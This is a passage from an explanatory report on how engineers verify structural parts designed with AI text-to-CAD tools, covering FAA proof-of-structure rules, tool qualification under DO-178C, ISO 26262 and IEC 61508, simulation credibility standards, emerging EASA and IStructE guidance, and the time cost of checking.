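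A second engineer can also repeat the calculations without using the first engineer's model. This might have caught the error in the under-reinforced slab that CROSS described. According to Livesey, in *Safety Report Examples*, the slab had to support a masonry wall, but the computer model apparently contained a concrete one. A concrete wall can act as a deep beam and help carry the load, while a masonry wall mostly adds weight, which may explain why the slab had too little reinforcement.

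Building Engineer's *Structural engineer alerts authority to inadequate steel beam designs* reports another case, in which an engineer checking applications for a local authority found steel beams that software users had wrongly treated as "fully restrained". The term means that something, usually a floor, stops the beam from twisting sideways. Without that support, a slender beam fails at a lower load. The software had no data on what would hold the beams in the finished house, so its calculations relied on the user's answer.

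A design check can easily lose its independence. Building Engineer's *CROSS UK Report 1298*, about the fraudulent reuse of another engineer's calculations, warns that people who copy a design have probably not considered its implicit assumptions. A tool trained on past designs can also copy their assumptions, and a second model with similar training may fail to flag them.

A physical test includes effects that the calculation left out, because it uses the real part, its bolts and the structure it is bolted to. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Proof of Structure* (2014) advises engineers to investigate any mismatch between test and analysis, whether or not the part breaks early. If the pedal bracket holds but moves twice as far as predicted, the panel behind it may be bending. By this standard, engineers also needed to explain why the Goddard brackets failed only at over three times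 the predicted load. But pushing the pedal with 500 newtons does not show what happens at 2,000.

### Proof of structure for airliners

The FAA's strength rules for airliners apply to the finished structure, regardless of who or what designed it. Section 25.303 in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Strength and deformation* (2010) sets a factor of safety of 1.5 on the limit load unless another rule specifies a different factor. Under section 25.305, the structure must carry the limit load without harmful permanent deformation and the ultimate load without failing. With the 1.5 factor, a fitting with a limit load of 10 kN must hold 15 kN without failing.

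Under section 25.307 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Proof of structure*, the manufacturer must show compliance "for each critical loading condition". It may rely on analysis only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure, and otherwise it must test the structure.

The FAA's guidance, which is not mandatory, bases the amount of testing on how closely a structure resembles ones that engineers have already tested:

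| Kind of structure | Compared with tested designs | Usual proof |
|---|---|---|
| New | Significantly different geometry, load paths or materials | Analysis and new tests to limit and ultimate load |
| Similar new | Comparable design concepts and materials | Analysis and limited extra tests |
| Derivative | Nearly identical, including stress levels | Analysis backed by earlier tests |

A manufacturer can also rely on tests alone. If the part is the only path for a flight load, the test loads must then be higher, because the tested sample may be stronger than average. For metals, the guidance accepts an extra factor of 1.15, so the fitting would have to hold 17.25 kN.

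Standard formulas are acceptable where the load paths are well defined. For complex structures, the FAA considers finite element models reliable only when full-scale tests have validated them. A topology-optimized bracket with a dozen branching arms would probably count as new structure, so its first version would need strength tests.

Later versions of a design might not need new tests. The guidance gives the example of a heavier aircraft in which some members become thicker but the layout stays the same, and accepts that the earlier tests may be enough. A parametric model suits this kind of change because an engineer can thicken one arm and leave the rest alone. Running the optimizer again with a load in a new direction could move every arm, and the manufacturer might then be unable to rely on its earlier tests.

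These rules also help prevent missing loads. Part 25 prescribes many load conditions, including gusts and manoeuvres, so a manufacturer doesn't have to identify them from scratch. The methods used to calculate the loads need evidence too. The matching rule from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), *CS 25.301 Loads*, requires in-flight measurements to validate these methods unless the manufacturer can show that they are reliable. But no rule can list every possible load, including all the ways a mechanic might lean on a bracket.

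### When a tool needs qualification

Other standards apply to the tools that engineers use. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, a developer must qualify a tool if it replaces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. Qualification means collecting evidence that the tool is reliable enough for a particular use.

DO-178C sorts tools by the damage they could do. Criterion 1 covers a tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software, such as a code generator, because it could insert an error. Criterion 3 covers a tool that could only miss an error, such as a program that runs tests. Criterion 2, which is stricter than criterion 3, applies if the developer also uses such a tool's results to justify skipping another process.

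For the most critical software, the three criteria correspond to tool qualification levels TQL-1, TQL-4 and TQL-5 respectively. A companion standard, DO-330, sets out the evidence required for each level, and TQL-1 requires the most.

Part 8 of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, combines two judgments. Tool impact is TI1 if an error in the tool could not introduce or hide a fault in a safety-related part, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is TD1 if later steps are very likely to prevent or catch the error, TD2 if they are moderately likely to, and TD3 in all other cases. Together they give a tool confidence level:

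| Tool impact | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. The developer has to qualify a tool at TCL2 or TCL3, using methods that depend on how dangerous a failure of the vehicle system would be.

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, defines three classes of software tools. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that contributes to the system's executable code. A T2 tool may fail to reveal a defect but can't create one in the code. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that contributes to the code.

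None of these standards covers a CAD program that draws a metal bracket. DO-178C applies to airborne software, although other fields can adopt the methods in DO-330. ISO 26262 applies to electrical and electronic systems in vehicles. If the pedal bracket positions a sensor for an electronic brake, a manufacturer can assign the bracket a safety requirement, but the standard has no method for proving the metal's strength. Read literally, IEC 61508 would place a text-to-CAD tool in T1, the least demanding class, because a bracket contains no code.

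### Classifying a tool that designs a pedal bracket

The logic of these standards is still useful for CAD. Suppose a car maker uses a text-to-CAD tool to propose a brake-pedal bracket and classifies the tool as if ISO 26262 applied. A misplaced hole or a thin wall could end up in the car, so the tool's impact level would be TI2.

With full checking, an engineer works out the loads from how drivers use the pedal, without relying on the tool's list, and recalculates the stresses in separate software. Inspectors measure the first bracket, and a technician loads it to 2,000 newtons. These checks would very likely expose an error. That supports TD1 and therefore TCL1, so the car maker wouldn't have to qualify the tool.

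If the designer only looks at the bracket on the screen before sending it to production, error detection is rated TD3, so the tool is at TCL3. ISO 26262 rates the most dangerous failures, including some brake failures, ASIL D. For these, it highly recommends either validating the tool or choosing one that its supplier developed under a safety standard. Both would be difficult for a general language model that accepts any request and whose supplier updates it every few months.

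The other two standards lead to similar results if the bracket takes the place of software:

| Standard, by analogy | Output fully checked | Output unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, most critical level | No qualification | TQL-1 |
| ISO 26262 part 8 | TCL1, no qualification | TCL3 |
| IEC 61508 | T3, with the checks as protection | T3, with evidence that the tool meets its specification |

This classification covers only errors made by the tool. Suppose the brief specifies 500 newtons, and the tool designs a steel bracket with a peak stress of 100 MPa. The steel yields at 250 MPa, so the bracket has a safety factor of 2.5. If the load in service is 2,000 newtons, the calculated stress is 400 MPa and the bracket bends. The tool followed the brief correctly, so even a perfectly qualified tool could have produced this bracket.

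If the tool chose the 500 newtons itself, the low figure is the tool's error. An engineer who checks the bracket at 500 newtons can't detect that error, however carefully they calculate the stress, so the check is only TD3 for it.

### When to trust a simulation

Simulation standards call for evidence about the inputs as well as the software. NASA developed its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. During the flight, engineers estimated the damage from a foam strike using a model whose test data came from pieces hundreds of times smaller than the foam that hit the shuttle. The model predicted damage deeper than the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers discounted this result because they believed the model overestimated damage.

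The standard's first step is to assess how serious a wrong decision would be and how much the decision depends on the simulation. The second is to grade the simulation's credibility from 0 to 4 on eight factors. Besides verification and validation, these include input pedigree (how good the evidence for the inputs is) and results robustness (how much the results change when the inputs change). A load that a language agent guessed would score badly on input pedigree, even if the solver handled it perfectly. Varying the load would show whether the guess significantly affected the results.

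The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes several standards in this area. V&V 10 covers solid mechanics, including the stress analysis of a bracket. V&V 40, for medical devices, asks for more evidence when a simulation has more influence on a decision and when the consequences of being wrong are worse. V&V 20, for fluid flow and heat transfer, provides a way to estimate a model's error that also works for a simple bracket test:

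e = S − D

u = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

The error *e* = *S* − *D* is the difference between the simulated result *S* and the measured result *D*. The uncertainty *u* combines the uncertainties in the numerical solution, the inputs and the measurement. The model's own error probably lies between *e* − *u* and *e* + *u*.

Suppose the simulated pedal bracket bends by 1.00 mm under the test load and the real one by 1.12 mm. If the three uncertainties are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.03 mm, then *e* is −0.12 mm and *u* is about 0.06 mm. The model underestimates the bending by roughly 0.06 to 0.18 mm, so something in it is too stiff. This result applies to the load in the test, and a sideways kick could bend the bracket in a way the test didn't measure.

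### What regulators and professional bodies require

EASA has come closest to a rule for AI design tools. In a September 2026 conference paper, it proposes that AI tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified" (EASA, 2026). If an organisation relies on an output in safety-related work without that verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The proposal essentially extends the reasoning of DO-178C to AI tools in any part of aviation. It is a statement of approach and is not yet binding.

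EASA's formal rules are less advanced. Its first proposal, from November 2025, contains general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March and that a second proposal will adapt the standards to individual fields of aviation. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller) lists tools as a separate strand of the agency's work, called "Trustworthy AI tools", for 2024 to 2027.

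International standards are also being developed. *AI-based Tooling* (2026), from ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, notes that the draft of ISO 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. An aviation standard on AI, ED-324/ARP6983, was due at the end of 2026.

The FAA doesn't seem to have published a position on manufacturers' use of AI to design structures, so section 25.307 applies as it would to any other part. According to AIN (2025), the agency bars its own staff from citing generative AI as direct evidence or authority for a decision. In November 2026, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said the agency was exploring AI to help certify new kinds of aircraft (Daleo, 2026, *Bedford*).

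For buildings, the UK's Institution of Structural Engineers suggests in *Implementing AI in structural engineering* that a senior engineer review any designs AI produces, because the AI may make an error. Firms should tell clients what they use AI for, give staff a way to report safety concerns, and be able to shut down an unsafe tool and trace the projects it may have affected. The guidance also suggests withholding the tools from the most junior engineers until they have shown they understand the process themselves. This is sensible, since a reviewer who has never sized a beam may not notice that a load is missing.

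In separate advice on language models, IStructE warns that they can't reliably perform calculations. That warning is out of date for models that write and run code to do the arithmetic. Bekele (2026), in *Can we trust AI with critical engineering calculations?*, raises a more lasting problem. He accepts that models can run calculations but doubts that an engineer can reliably trace the result to a published standard or defend it in a design review.

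A person or company is still responsible for the design. A US aircraft manufacturer certifies that its design complies with the rules, and the FAA or people it has authorised decide whether it does. In Europe, an approved design organisation must have its evidence of compliance checked independently. IStructE says the law in many jurisdictions requires "competent persons" to carry out structural design, but its guidance does not settle whether a firm that uses AI to design meets that requirement. US engineers put their seal on structural drawings. Duncan's supervisor sealed the Hyatt drawings and lost his licence, even though Duncan had run the project.

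CROSS doesn't seem to have published any reports of incidents involving AI-generated designs, but the people who voluntarily submit reports may not know that a colleague used AI.

### Whether checking cancels the time saved

A common objection is that a tool saves no time if engineers have to check everything it produces. IBTimes UK's *GPT-6 Astra's 'Vibecoded' Machine Parts Thrill the Internet* (2026) reports engineers' warnings that parts designed by the model aren't yet safe to build. If each part needs days of analysis and testing, producing the first version in a minute may seem unimportant.

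But a safety-critical part needs most of those checks even if a person designs it. The hand designs for the EXCITE bracket took about 32 working hours in total, and the generated ones took about half an hour. If checking takes 40 hours either way, the totals are 72 and 40.5 hours, so the tool saves 31.5 hours. That saving would disappear only if the generated bracket needed at least 31.5 more hours of checking than the hand-designed one.

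A generated part with an unfamiliar shape may need strength tests that a plain bracket wouldn't. People also learn about a part while designing it. An engineer who draws a pedal bracket has to decide where the driver's foot pushes, and may realise that the foot could slip sideways. If a tool generates the bracket, the reviewer may be the first person to think about this. No published study seems to have measured the total time needed to design and check comparable mechanical parts.

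A firm that designs many similar parts could qualify the tool once and then check each part less. If qualification took 2,000 hours and saved 10 hours per part, the firm would recover the time after 200 parts, provided the supplier didn't change the model before then. The firm could reasonably drop checks for errors that qualification had shown to be unlikely, such as misplaced holes. It would still have to review the loads for every new use, because the evidence about the tool wouldn't show whether a brief had left out a load.
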